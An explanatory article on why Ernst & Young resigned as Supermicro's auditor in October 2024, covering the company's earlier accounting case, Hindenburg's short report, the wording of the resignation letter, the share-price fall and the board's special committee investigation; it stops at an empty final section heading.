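# EY's October 2024 resignation as Supermicro's auditor

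## Supermicro's accounting record and EY's first warning, 2017 to September 2024

Super Micro Computer, Inc., known as Supermicro, is a Californian maker of computer servers and a large supplier of servers for artificial intelligence. In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young LLP (EY) resigned as its auditor during its first audit of the company, saying it could no longer rely on what Supermicro's management and its board's audit committee told it. EY dated its resignation letter 24 October, and Supermicro disclosed the resignation on 30 October in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Supermicro had previously lost its Nasdaq listing for ten months because of an earlier accounting scandal, and EY had already warned the company's directors once, in July.

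Charles Liang, an engineer, founded Supermicro in 1993 with his wife, Sara Liu, and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and has been its chief executive and chairman ever since. The company started as a maker of motherboards. Its range now runs from compact blade servers to large AI appliances, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supermicro shares plummet 33% after auditor resigns* (2024). It had sales of about $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2017 (its financial years end on 30 June), but attracted little attention until the AI boom. Supermicro builds servers around processors from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its revenue more than doubled in fiscal year 2024. According to Hindenburg Research's *Super Micro*, a hostile report from August 2024, its market value rose from $2.2 billion at the end of 2021 to $35 billion. The stock joined the S&P 500 index in March 2024 and the Nasdaq 100 in late July,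 so funds that track those indexes had to hold it.

### What an auditor relies on

Companies listed in the United States publish their annual accounts in a filing called Form 10-K. Executives prepare the accounts and an outside audit firm tests them. The auditor compares samples of transactions with contracts, invoices and shipping papers, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and watches staff count the inventory. These tests are much less likely to catch things that leave no trace in the records, such as a private promise that a customer may return the goods. For these, the auditor relies partly on management representations, which are statements in which executives confirm, for example, that the records are complete and that they have disclosed every deal with a relative's company. US auditing standards require these statements in writing and do not accept them as a substitute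 for testing. If the auditor stops believing them, more testing may not solve the problem, because the same executives supply the documents and the explanations. Auditors raise such concerns with the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting and deal with the auditor.

The auditor of a large company gives one opinion on the accounts and another on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. A material weakness is a flaw in those procedures that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will go uncaught. If there is even one, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on internal control. The auditor can still give a clean opinion on the accounts after checking the figures by other means and finding them right.

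Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* describes the COSO Framework, which covers internal controls, as industry-standard guidance from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Principle 1 calls for a commitment to integrity and ethical values. Principle 2 calls for a board of directors that is independent of management and oversees internal control. Both belong to what the framework calls the control environment, because procedures do little good if top managers are willing to bypass them and no director will stop them.

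### The accounting case of 2017 to 2020

On 3 August 2017 Supermicro announced its results for the year that had just ended, but then failed to file its Form 10-K. The audit committee had opened an investigation that month, mainly into revenue recognition, the point at which the company counted a sale as revenue. Outside lawyers and forensic accountants working for them assisted the committee. In September the company told investors that its auditor, then Deloitte & Touche, needed the investigation to complete the audit.

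Chief financial officer Howard Hideshima resigned in January 2018, as did Liaw, who ran international sales, and Phidias Chou, who ran worldwide sales. Supermicro did not file its *Form 10-K* for fiscal year 2017 until May 2019. The filing listed the sales executives' resignations among the steps the company had taken to repair its controls. It also restated (corrected) the company's published accounts for fiscal years 2015 and 2016.

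Nasdaq notified Supermicro in February 2018 that its late reports broke the listing rules (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Inc. Announces Receipt of Non-Compliance Letter from Nasdaq*, 2018), and suspended trading in the stock in August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Charles Liang* (2020) places the delisting between March 2019 and January 2020, though many later accounts date it to 2018. Nasdaq then approved the stock's return, and Supermicro (2020) expected trading to resume on about 14 January 2020.

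Deloitte's report on internal control, which Supermicro included in the 2019 filing, describes a culture of "aggressively focusing on quarterly revenue". It says some officers and managers had known of, condoned or taken part in conduct that was "inconsistent with a commitment to integrity and ethical values", which is nearly the wording of Principle 1. Some had also failed to raise important accounting matters with the audit committee and Deloitte, and in one transaction employees appeared to have tried to obscure the facts from both. The deficiencies affected every principle of the control environment, including Principle 2.

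Liang gave a milder account. In a letter to business partners, Supermicro (2019) maintained that every reported sale had been real, that the core issue was timing, and that controls had failed to keep pace with growth. Much of what the SEC later found does concern timing. On 25 August 2020 the SEC (2020) announced a settlement in which Supermicro agreed to pay $17.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The commission found that from at least fiscal year 2015 through 2017 executives had pushed staff to maximize revenue at the end of each quarter, and that the company had booked sales too early in several ways:

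- It sent goods to warehouses, or asked freight companies to hold them, and recorded the revenue before the customer had received anything. In a few cases the goods had not left Supermicro's own building.
- One large customer's orders specified that the sale was complete only on delivery. Supermicro recorded the revenue on shipment, more than $45 million of it over three years.
- A distributor was regularly months behind with its bills, and Supermicro had information that it could pay only once its own customers had paid. Accounting rules required Supermicro to wait for the cash. It booked more than $150 million early.
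- Staff shipped machines that they knew to be unfinished or wrongly assembled, so that the sale would fall within the quarter.

Besides the timing problems, Supermicro had understated its expenses, partly by using money set aside for customers' marketing to pay for storage, repairs and Christmas gifts. Hideshima agreed to pay more than $300,000 in disgorgement and interest, plus a $50,000 penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings. Liang repaid the company $2.122 million in profits from selling stock. The SEC did not charge him with misconduct. The law under which he paid applies when misconduct at a company leads to a restatement, even if the chief executive committed none.

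### The people who came back

Supermicro stated in its August 2020 annual report that it had remedied the weaknesses in all five components of the COSO Framework, and in November Liang told analysts that the troubles were "totally behind us now". Both statements appear in Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Consolidated Amended Complaint for Violations of Federal Securities Laws* (2025), in which investors allege they were false.

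Some of those who had left then returned. Liaw came back as a consultant in May 2021, later became an employee, and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*. (Prosecutors charged him in an unrelated export case in March 2026; he has pleaded not guilty.) Hindenburg Research used press reports and LinkedIn profiles to trace others. Salim Fedel, a sales vice president who left in March 2018, was back in October 2020, within three months of the settlement. Chou attended a company meeting in Taiwan in April 2024; one press report called him "deputy CEO" and another called him a consultant. Hideshima did not rejoin Supermicro, but in May 2023 he became a consultant to Ablecom, a supplier run by one of Liang's brothers. Kevin Bauer, who had been finance chief during the restatement, resigned in January 2021, and David Weigand,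 the chief compliance officer, replaced him.

Supermicro had presented the sales executives' departures to investors as part of its remediation. Although no accounting rule forbids rehiring, an auditor assessing Principle 1 would have reason to ask why the company had partly reversed that remediation. The board's special committee examined that question later in 2024.

### EY's warning in July 2024

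Deloitte remained auditor through fiscal year 2023. In its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for reporting major events, Supermicro announced that its audit committee had approved EY on 9 March 2023 to audit fiscal year 2024. EY's engagement began on 15 March, according to a later filing quoted by the investor news service TipRanks. Supermicro reported that it had had no disagreements with Deloitte over accounting or the scope of the audits since July 2020, and that Deloitte's opinions on the accounts for fiscal years 2021 and 2022 contained no reservations.

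Fiscal year 2024 closed on 30 June 2024. In late July EY told the audit committee that it had concerns. The public account of them is a single sentence from Supermicro's filing of 30 October, which TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant* reproduces. EY was worried about "governance, transparency and completeness of communications to EY" and other internal control matters, and it thought the timely filing of the annual report was "at significant risk". Supermicro did not say who had failed to tell EY what. The phrase about completeness suggests that EY doubted whether it was being told everything, and Deloitte had reported the same kind of failing five years before. The board responded by appointing the special committee.

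Investors knew none of this in July. Supermicro held its usual earnings call on 6 August, and the first public criticism of its accounts came from a third party.

### Hindenburg's report and the late Form 10-K

Hindenburg Research, a short seller, published its report on 27 August 2024. The firm had sold borrowed Supermicro shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so it stood to profit if the report pushed the price down. It disclosed this position in the report and described the contents as its opinion. The research took three months and drew on lawsuits, company registers, trade records and interviews with former employees and customers, most of them anonymous.

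Hindenburg's central accusation was that Supermicro had resumed its old revenue practices. A former salesperson described persuading distributors to forecast orders they did not need, shipping part of the order and later finding an excuse for not sending the rest. An employee of Crusoe, a cloud company, recalled that an order of 1,000 AI processors arrived in March 2024, at the end of a quarter, and that about 40 percent of the cards failed. Hindenburg also drew on an April 2024 lawsuit by Bob Luong, the former head of Supermicro's global services. Luong alleged that the company had booked revenue on products that were faulty or that it could not yet deliver and install, and that it had fired him for objecting.

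A second group of allegations concerned Liang's family. Supermicro had disclosed paying $983 million over three years to Ablecom and Compuware, two Taiwanese suppliers that his brothers run. Hindenburg argued that outsiders could not tell whether the prices were fair. Prices that were too low would make Supermicro's profit margin look better than it was, and prices that were too high would move shareholders' money to the family. Hindenburg added that other businesses belonging to the brothers appeared to supply or resell Supermicro products without disclosure.

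Hindenburg also reported that about $210 million of Supermicro products reached Russia despite US export bans between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and June 2024. The total for roughly the two years before the invasion was $60.7 million.

The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The payments to the brothers' companies are well documented in Supermicro's own filings. The trade records show where goods ended up, but Hindenburg conceded that Supermicro appeared to have stopped shipping directly to Russia, and it only inferred that the company knew what intermediaries were doing. A box of faulty processors at quarter-end is consistent with both the revenue practices of 2015 to 2017 and ordinary bad manufacturing. Unlike Hindenburg, EY could ask for the contracts and ledger needed to tell which it was.

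On 28 August, the day after Hindenburg's report, Supermicro announced that it would not file its Form 10-K on time because it needed longer to assess its internal controls. It did not change the results it had already announced, Gao and Hsiao reported for DIGITIMES Asia. The shares fell by as much as 26 percent in the day after the report, according to Fortune (2024). EY had told the audit committee in July, about a month earlier, that the filing date was in danger, so its concerns about the audit predated the report and cannot have been a reaction to it. This order of events does not prove Hindenburg right. The parts of the July warning that Supermicro later disclosed overlap with the report on governance and controls, but contain nothing about Russia or any particular sale.

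Liang replied on 3 September in an open letter to customers and partners. He wrote that the report contained "false or inaccurate statements" and misleading presentations of information that was already public, and that short sellers publish such reports to push prices down. He promised to answer the claims "in due course" but rebutted none of them individually. He also wrote that the audit committee had decided to delay the Form 10-K, that a board committee was reviewing internal controls and other matters, and that the company did not expect material changes to its results for the fiscal year. He did not mention EY.

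The Form 10-K had been due on 29 August. In a notice dated 17 September, Nasdaq cited the same rule as in February 2018. Supermicro disclosed the notice three days later in *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Announces Receipt of Non-Compliance Letter from Nasdaq* (2024). The notice did not affect trading, but it gave Supermicro 60 days to file the report or submit a plan for doing so. If Nasdaq accepted the plan, it could extend the deadline to late February 2025 at the latest.

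On 26 September, four weeks before EY resigned, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation. According to Capital Brief, the investigation concerned a former employee's claims that Supermicro had tried to overstate its revenue.

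## The resignation letter and the fall in the share price, October to November 2024

The special committee reported interim findings to EY on 2 October 2024, according to a later company statement in TipRanks' *Supermicro concludes review, adopts all special committee recommendations*. The findings did not settle the concerns that EY had raised in July. According to Supermicro's filing of 30 October, which Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann quotes in the investors' complaint, EY received additional information through the committee's review, told the committee that this information raised new questions, and resigned on 24 October.

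EY resigned on Thursday 24 October. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a company has four business days to report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, and Supermicro filed on the last of them, Wednesday 30 October. Until then, investors traded the shares for three full days without knowing that the company had no auditor.

A departing auditor writes to the SEC to state whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. EY's letter is dated 29 October, and Supermicro attached it to the Form 8-K as Exhibit 16.1. EY agreed with only certain parts of the filing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Super Micro Computer plummets 34% as Ernst & Young resigns as auditor* (2024), which does not list them. Partial agreement is common in such letters, because a former auditor often has no basis for judging a company's statements about its plans or its board's deliberations. It does not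 mean that EY denied the rest of the filing, but EY did not confirm the whole of it either.

### What EY wrote

In the one sentence of the resignation letter that Supermicro quoted, EY attributed its decision to "information that has recently come to our attention". EY had doubted since July that it was being told everything, but stayed on for three months until this newer information changed its mind. The most likely source is the special committee's review, given what Supermicro reported about EY's new questions, but neither EY nor Supermicro identified the information.

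EY wrote that it could no longer "rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations". The chief executive and the chief financial officer normally sign these written representations, and an auditor that does not believe the representations lacks required evidence. The investors' lawyers conclude that EY must have meant Liang and Weigand. That is a reasonable inference about who would have signed, but EY named nobody in the published sentence.

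The mention of the audit committee is more unusual. Auditors ask its members what they know about suspected fraud, complaints from staff and deals with relatives. If an auditor distrusts only a finance chief, the committee can investigate and replace that person, and the audit can continue. EY had also lost confidence in the committee members who would have to do this.

EY was also "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". In auditing, association means allowing a company to use the auditor's name in a document that contains its accounts, so EY was refusing more than a clean opinion. A compromise would not have helped Supermicro much, because the SEC does not accept an annual report if the auditor declines to give an opinion on the accounts or qualifies its opinion because of work it could not do. The SEC does accept an adverse opinion on internal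 control, such as Deloitte gave Supermicro in 2019. If EY had found weak procedures but still trusted the people running them, it could have finished the audit and given the same kind of opinion.

Finally, EY had concluded that it could not continue "in accordance with applicable law or professional obligations". This wording presents the resignation as a duty, whereas "unwilling" alone would suggest a choice. EY cited no particular law or standard. The simplest reading is that professional standards require sufficient evidence for an opinion, and EY no longer expected to get it. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act also sets out a procedure for an auditor that comes across a likely illegal act, which can end in a report to the SEC if the board fails to respond. The passages Supermicro quoted from the letter do not refer to that procedure.

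In the published sentence, EY does not cite a transaction or a misstated figure, name anyone, or withdraw its earlier work. An outside accountant must review a company's quarterly accounts before they are filed, so EY would have reviewed Supermicro's figures for the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024. If EY had told Supermicro that investors should stop relying on those reviews, the company would have had to report it under a separate item of Form 8-K. The quoted passage contains no such notice, but this is only weak evidence that EY had not found a specific error in those quarters, because an auditor can distrust its sources without yet knowing which numbers are wrong.

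### The doubts about integrity and the board

The most quoted phrases of the episode come from Supermicro's account of what EY had told the special committee before resigning, not from the sentence that Supermicro quoted. EY said that the additional information raised questions about whether Supermicro "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values", as Principle 1 of the COSO Framework requires. EY also questioned the "ability and willingness" of the audit committee and the whole board to oversee Liang and other managers independently, which is the subject of Principle 2, and whether EY could rely on "certain members of management" and the audit committee.

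EY raised these points as questions, and it is not on record as answering those about the two principles. Deloitte had gone further in 2019, when it reported finding that some officers' conduct was inconsistent with such a commitment. EY did reach an answer on reliance. It had told the committee that it doubted whether it could rely on certain managers, but in its letter of 24 October it stated without qualification that it could not rely on "management".

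Principle 2 also helps explain why an investigation by the board could make matters worse. If what EY learned from the special committee's review made it doubt the directors' independence, a longer review under the same board might not have reassured EY.

### Wording taken from an SEC rule

Much of the letter's language is standard. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rule on changes of auditor, requires companies to disclose disagreements and "reportable events". A disagreement is a dispute over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by Cooley, the law firm that also advised Supermicro's special committee. Reportable events are certain warnings from the auditor, which companies must fully disclose even if they never disputed them. The warning described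 in Item 304(a)(1)(v)(B) closely matches EY's sentence.

| Element of EY's sentence | Item 304(a)(1)(v)(B) |
|---|---|
| Information has come to the auditor's attention | Same |
| The auditor can no longer rely on management's representations | Same |
| It can no longer rely on the audit committee's representations | Absent |
| It is unwilling to be associated with accounts prepared by management | Same, but as an alternative to the loss of reliance |
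| It cannot continue under the law or its professional obligations | Absent |

The formula is old. *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants* (2008), a parallel rule for small companies in the Code of Federal Regulations that has since been repealed, used similar wording.

A firm of EY's size would know that these words oblige a client to publish them. If EY had written only that it was resigning, Supermicro would have had to announce the departure, but Item 304 does not require a company to give an auditor's reasons when there has been no disagreement or reportable event. The close match is good evidence that EY meant the market to know. According to SEC staff guidance, the disclosure also had to cover the two most recent fiscal years and the months up to the resignation, which is probably why Supermicro revealed the July warning at all.

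A company has to make this disclosure when its auditor has lost trust in management, whether or not anyone has found an error, so the letter's match with the SEC's wording is not evidence that any figure was false. Woo Jin Ho, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said he had never seen language like the letter's, and Hindenburg's founder, Nathan Anderson, who had bet against the stock, called it among the strongest he had seen. Much of that language was the SEC's, though auditors rarely have occasion to use it. EY's own additions, above all the one about the audit committee, are more telling than the parts that sound most severe.

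### The fall in the share price

Supermicro filed the Form 8-K on the morning of 30 October, before the market opened. The shares were already down about 32 percent in early trading when Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024) appeared. They closed that day at $33.07, down 32.7 percent from $49.12 the day before. Investors traded 236 million shares, about two fifths of the shares outstanding. Almost the whole fall came within hours of the filing, so there is little doubt that the filing caused it. The shares fell even though Supermicro stated in the filing that it did not expect to restate its accounts.

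Supermicro's shares fell by $16.05 each in one day, which cut its market value by roughly $9.5 billion. That estimate uses the count of about 593 million shares at the end of January 2025, the closest date for which the investors' complaint gives a figure.

The complaint describes this as Supermicro's largest one-day fall as a public company. Bloomberg's *Super Micro auditor Ernst & Young resigns, citing 'integrity' concerns* correctly describes it as the largest in six years. In October 2018, when the stock was not listed on the Nasdaq, it fell about 41 percent in a day after a Bloomberg article alleged that Chinese spies had planted chips on Supermicro's circuit boards. Supermicro denied the story.

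The shares fell a further 12 percent or so on 31 October and about 10.5 percent on 1 November. Compounded with the first day's fall, these losses lowered the price by about 47 percent over three days (0.673 × 0.88 × 0.895 ≈ 0.53). Intelligize gives a fall of 45 percent for the week to 1 November, probably because it starts from the previous Friday, when the price was a little lower. By either measure, the stock had lost all of its 2024 gain, which was about 73 percent on the eve of the announcement.

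Technology stocks fell generally on 31 October, when the Nasdaq Composite index lost almost 3 percent, but this accounts for only a small part of Supermicro's decline.

### Why investors sold

Analysts at the investment bank Needham suspended their rating of the stock on 30 October. They pointed out that a Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) seldom drops a client, and even more rarely because it cannot rely on management and the audit committee. They asked why investors should trust management's statements if EY would not. Analysts who value a company from its reported sales and profits have little to work with when those reports are in doubt. Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho, who was less alarmed, kept a neutral rating and a target price of $45 while the shares were trading at about $28, Quartz reported.

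Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, found only two cases between 1 January and 24 October 2024 in which an audit firm had resigned from a public company because it could not trust management. She published that count on the day EY wrote its letter, before anyone outside knew of it, so the Supermicro case cannot have influenced what she chose to count. EY had left another client earlier that year, the solar company SunPower, over concerns about accounting irregularities. SunPower later filed for bankruptcy, according to The Deep Dive's *Super Micro’s Auditors Quit Amid Governance Concerns, Stock Plummets*. These cases are too few to support a forecast, but investors who remembered SunPower had a recent example of a company going bankrupt after EY left.

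The complaint also quotes a former EY director who argued that such governance problems do not appear within a single year and must have existed earlier. If so, they existed while Deloitte was giving clean opinions. But this is a general observation, and the complaint does not say the director worked on the Supermicro audit. Most of the harshest comments about the resignation come from this complaint, and the plaintiffs need to show that the news caused shareholders' losses.

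Investors also had a reason to sell even if they did not suspect fraud. Supermicro's Form 10-K was already two months late, and Nasdaq's deadline for the report or a plan to file it was 16 November. The company had to find an auditor willing to replace EY, and that auditor would have to redo much of EY's work. Without an auditor, Supermicro could not properly file its next quarterly report either, and on 13 November it announced that this report would also be late. If it failed to file, Nasdaq could delist it for a second time, and index funds would then have to sell. The price alone is not enough to tell how much of the fall was due to this risk and how much to distrust of the accounts, but the rally of February 2025, as the company approached its final deadline, suggests that the risk of delisting had been a substantial part.

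### The sales figures of 5 November

On 5 November Supermicro (2024) published preliminary figures for the quarter ended 30 September. It expected sales of $5.9 billion to $6.0 billion, down from an earlier forecast of $6.0 billion to $7.0 billion, which lowered the midpoint by about 8 percent. Its forecast for the following quarter was also weak. The next day Benzinga's *Super Micro Analysts Need More Clarity On Auditor Resignation, Await 10-K Filing* (2024) reported that the shares were down 23 percent at $21.29 at the time of publication.

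Accounts that measure the fall from $49.12 on the eve of the resignation to this low of $21.29 therefore combine the effects of the resignation and the sales figures. The 23 percent fall after the sales figures implies a closing price of about $27.71 on 5 November. The shares had thus lost about $21.41 before the figures came out, and they lost another $6.42 afterwards. About three quarters of the loss came before the sales figures, and the resignation is the main explanation for that part.

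It is harder to say what caused the remaining quarter of the fall. Supermicro's announcement on 5 November included a favorable preliminary report from the special committee, which should have helped the price if investors believed it. Needham's analysts complained that management had not addressed the questions about the auditor, and disappointment about that may have caused some of the selling on 6 November. Investors may also have judged the missed forecast more harshly because no auditor would vouch for the company's figures.

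By 13 November the shares were 82 percent below their March peak, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Delays Another Filing After Auditors Resignation* (2024). That figure is a poor measure of the effect of EY's resignation, because the stock had lost more than half its value between March and 29 October, before the resignation was public.

### The lenders

Supermicro's loan agreements required it to deliver audited accounts by fixed dates, and it had begun to miss those deadlines before EY resigned. In a September filing, Super Micro Computer (2024) reported that lenders led by Bank of America had extended their deadline from 28 September to 27 November. In exchange, among other terms, the lenders held back $70 million of what the company could otherwise have borrowed against its US assets.

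A second lender, Cathay Bank, was due to receive the accounts on 28 October. That day it agreed to wait until 31 December, on condition that Supermicro keep at least $150 million of unrestricted cash at all times, according to the filing reproduced in Moomoo's *On Oct 28 Super Micro Computer Entered Third Amendment*. Supermicro disclosed the change on 1 November, during the sell-off, but the dates do not suggest that the bank was responding to the resignation. The bank signed two days before the news became public, and Supermicro needed more time anyway because the accounts were already late. Supermicro knew that EY had resigned when the bank signed, but whether it had told Cathay is not on record. The cash requirement gave the bank some protection, though $150 million was a modest sum for a company with quarterly sales of almost $6 billion.

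Supermicro repaid both loans and ended the agreements on 20 November, before either extension expired and a week before Bank of America's deadline. This freed it from the agreements' deadlines. The shares fell 10.4 percent on 26 November after the company disclosed the repayments, as reported in Benzinga's *SMCI Stock Slumps 10% As Loan Agreements With Banks End* (2024).

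## Supermicro's disagreement and its board's investigation, October to December 2024

Supermicro objected to EY's resignation from the start, but its reason changed. In its 30 October filing, the company disagreed with the decision because the special committee had not yet finished its work. This objection was about timing and left open the possibility that the committee would agree with EY. By 2 December, the company was reporting that EY had reached the wrong conclusion.

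Supermicro's *Form 10-Q* for the September quarter, which it filed late, in early 2025, gives a second reason for disagreeing with EY's decision to resign, which is that many of EY's audit procedures were incomplete. This does not answer EY's stated reason for leaving, because finishing the procedures would have required relying on the same managers. The complaint about the committee is stronger, because EY acted on information from an investigation that was still collecting evidence. Apart from what it had disclosed on 30 October, Supermicro reported no dispute with EY over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit.

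On 5 November Supermicro published a statement from the committee alongside its disappointing sales figures. On EY's initial concerns, the committee had so far found "no evidence of fraud or misconduct" by management or the board, and it considered that the audit committee had acted independently. It still had other work to finish. Liang read the statement to analysts that day and said the company remained confident in its earlier financial reports, according to Supermicro's *First Quarter Fiscal 2025 Business Update Call* (2024). A colleague had already told them that the company would take no questions about EY or the late Form 10-K.

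Supermicro reported the committee's final findings on 2 December. In the committee's view, neither the facts nor the interim findings EY received on 2 October supported EY's resignation or its conclusions. In October the company had complained that EY did not wait for more evidence, but the committee now held that EY had misjudged the evidence it already had.

### The committee and its methods

When Supermicro announced the special committee on 30 August, it said only that the audit committee had received certain information. Investors learned two months later that the information came from EY. The special committee's only member was Susie Giordano, a lawyer who joined the board in August to lead the investigation. She had been interim general counsel at Intel and, as a Supermicro director, was entitled to the customary equity grant of $255,000, according to Gerut (2024), in *Super Micro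 whistleblower doubles down on claim he was fired*.

Giordano hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. The investigation lasted more than three months, and the lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on it and the accountants more than 2,500. They collected more than 9 million documents from 89 people, conducted 68 interviews, and met with EY and Deloitte. The committee reported that the company had promptly complied with every request.

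The team cannot have read every document. If the lawyers had spent all 9,000 hours reading, they would have had about four seconds for each one. The team must have used searches to choose what to read, as is normal in such investigations.

### Sales, exports and related parties

The committee examined 52 sales made between 1 April 2023 and 30 June 2024, two of which EY had picked. It checked orders, shipping papers and payments, and in some cases read emails. It "did not disagree" with how Supermicro had recorded revenue in any quarter.

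The committee chose the 52 sales by looking for large amounts, rehired staff, changed delivery dates and customers who bought heavily at the end of a quarter. The old abuses would most likely have recurred in such sales, so a clean result is more reassuring than one from 52 random sales, which would still have been compatible with errors in up to about 5.6 percent of all sales (at 95 percent confidence). But Supermicro did not disclose what share of its revenue the 52 sales represented. The committee also looked at returns and warranties, and found no "pattern or practice" of shipping incomplete products near the end of a quarter, which does not exclude isolated cases.

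EY had also pointed to 11 export transactions. These and the two sales show that EY's concerns were more specific than the general warning Supermicro disclosed in October, though the company did not explain when or why EY raised them. The committee examined whether the shipments complied with US law at the time. It collected documents from 34 people and relied partly on reviews by other outside lawyers. It found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted, and it identified no illegal sales to Russia.

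Supermicro's disclosures about the investigation did not mention China (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). Prosecutors later charged Liaw with diverting servers to China, and the alleged scheme was under way during the investigation (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A review of 11 transactions could easily have missed it.

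The committee also reviewed Hindenburg's claim that Supermicro had failed to disclose deals with businesses connected to Liang's family. It concluded that Supermicro had disclosed these businesses wherever the rules required. One had become a related party only during fiscal year 2024, and the company would disclose it in the coming Form 10-K. The published findings do not cover Hindenburg's question about whether Supermicro paid the Liang brothers' companies fair prices.

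### What Supermicro had not told EY

The committee was most critical of how Supermicro handled nine people who resigned after the 2017 investigation and later returned as employees or contractors. It accepted that rehiring them was reasonable business judgment. An important reason was that the 2017 investigation had not found that any of them meant to misstate the accounts. But the company had not always followed its "guardrails", apparently limits on what the returning staff could do, and its instructions about them were sometimes vague. It had also failed to promptly tell the audit committee, the auditor or both about some of the rehirings.

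In June 2024, the last month of the fiscal year EY was auditing, Supermicro hired its former chief financial officer as a consultant without telling EY beforehand. The company did not name him, but the description fits Howard Hideshima, whom Hindenburg had traced only to the supplier Ablecom. The contract may have contributed to EY's warning in July, but neither side has disclosed when EY found out about it. Supermicro had ended the arrangement by December.

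The committee held David Weigand primarily responsible for the lapses. He was in charge of the rehiring process, and he had been both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer for longer than the company had planned. The committee found no bad faith on his part or anyone else's. Weigand's responsibility for the lapses still supports part of EY's case, because he was one of the executives whose word EY had to rely on, and he was responsible for keeping from EY something it would obviously have wanted to know.

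The committee recommended that Supermicro:

- appoint a new chief financial officer "at the soonest practicable time", with extensive senior experience at a large public company;
- appoint a chief accounting officer, and a chief compliance officer who is not also the finance chief;
- appoint a general counsel and hire more in-house lawyers;
- keep better track of staff training and of the guardrails for rehired employees;
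- review its training on revenue recognition, including the role of accounting staff in sales, and make the guardrails less ambiguous.

The board adopted all of these recommendations on 27 November and promoted Kenneth Cheung, the corporate controller, to chief accounting officer. Weigand was to stay until the board named a successor, and Gerut found that he was still in the job in August 2026.

The committee gave the company's rapid growth, not the lapses, as its reason for replacing Weigand. David Weber, who directs a forensic accounting program at Salisbury University, was unconvinced. He told CFO Dive that the company had "whitewashed the allegations". He said it had denied everything that had worried EY, yet its finance chief was leaving and might have shown poor judgment.

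### Where the two accounts conflict

EY had to decide whether it could rely on what managers and directors told it. The committee asked whether the evidence raised "substantial concerns" about their integrity and their commitment to materially accurate accounts. The two questions carry different burdens of proof. Without proof of wrongdoing, a committee can report that it has no substantial concerns, but an auditor with serious unresolved doubts still cannot give a clean opinion.

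EY and the committee could therefore both be right about management. Supermicro may have recorded its sales correctly and still failed to tell EY things it needed to know, and the committee itself found something close to that. Its claim that the facts did not support EY's conclusions is too sweeping. In the committee's favor, one undisclosed consulting contract would be a weak reason to stop trusting management altogether, especially if the omission was careless. But EY never gave that contract as its reason, and it may have had others.

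EY's and Giordano's accounts of the audit committee are much harder to reconcile. EY had questioned whether its members were independent of Liang and no longer trusted their representations, whereas Giordano had "no reservations" about any member's independence. She was more guarded about their work, finding that they had "generally provided proper oversight" in the matters she investigated. If managers did not tell them about some of the rehires, the members may have been independent but poorly informed. That would be a good defense of their integrity, but an auditor would still have had reason to doubt that their answers were complete.

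EY had also questioned whether the board as a whole could oversee Liang. The special committee reported no misconduct by the board, but its published findings on independence cover only the audit committee.

### How far to trust the investigation

The board whose independence EY doubted had chosen the investigator, and Liang and his wife both sat on it. A committee of one also has nobody to dissent. On the other hand, a new director like Giordano has no past decisions to defend. In *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), Brian Burke, a litigator who has led hundreds of internal investigations, made this point about the newcomer leading Supermicro's next investigation.

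Weber objected that lawyers worked almost four fifths of the investigation's hours. He argued that accountants must be objective about what they find, whereas a lawyer's duty is to the client. He wanted Supermicro to consider publishing the full findings. The company published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the committee got from the evidence to its conclusions.

There may be an ordinary legal reason for this. Burke explained that a company that shows its lawyers' confidential work to one outsider may lose the right to withhold it from the SEC and from investors suing the company. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, which advises institutional investors on corporate governance, thought the investigation looked "solid" on its face and some of the errors were more about process than substance.

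Unlike Hindenburg, the investigators could read internal emails and contracts and question the staff involved. Their findings are therefore better evidence of whether Supermicro recorded the sampled sales correctly than Hindenburg's report is. They are weaker evidence of the directors' independence, because the board itself had appointed Giordano. EY also resigned after seeing the interim findings.

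EY does not appear to have replied publicly to the committee's findings. It did not respond when Gerut asked for comment, and CFO Dive could not immediately reach it. EY's letter to the SEC came before the committee's first public statement. Auditors must keep clients' information confidential, so EY's silence does not mean it accepted the findings.

### The rise in the share price

Supermicro's shares rose about 29 percent on 2 December, NBC New York reported, and closed at $42. (CFO Dive reported an 11 percent rise to the same close, probably measured from that morning's opening price.) The price was still about $7 lower than on the day before the news of EY's resignation.

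The committee's first statement, released with the weak sales figures, had not helped the shares in the same way. By December the company also had a new auditor, BDO, and had sent Nasdaq a plan for filing its late reports. Woo Jin Ho of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that finishing the investigation removed a major obstacle to filing audited accounts (Wollman and Ford, 2024, *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*). Investors could therefore have bought the shares because a delisting now seemed less likely, whether or not they thought EY had been wrong. Analysts at JPMorgan were waiting to see whether BDO would accept the committee's findings or do its own review.

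## The new auditor, the smuggling case and the courts, November 2024 to December 2026

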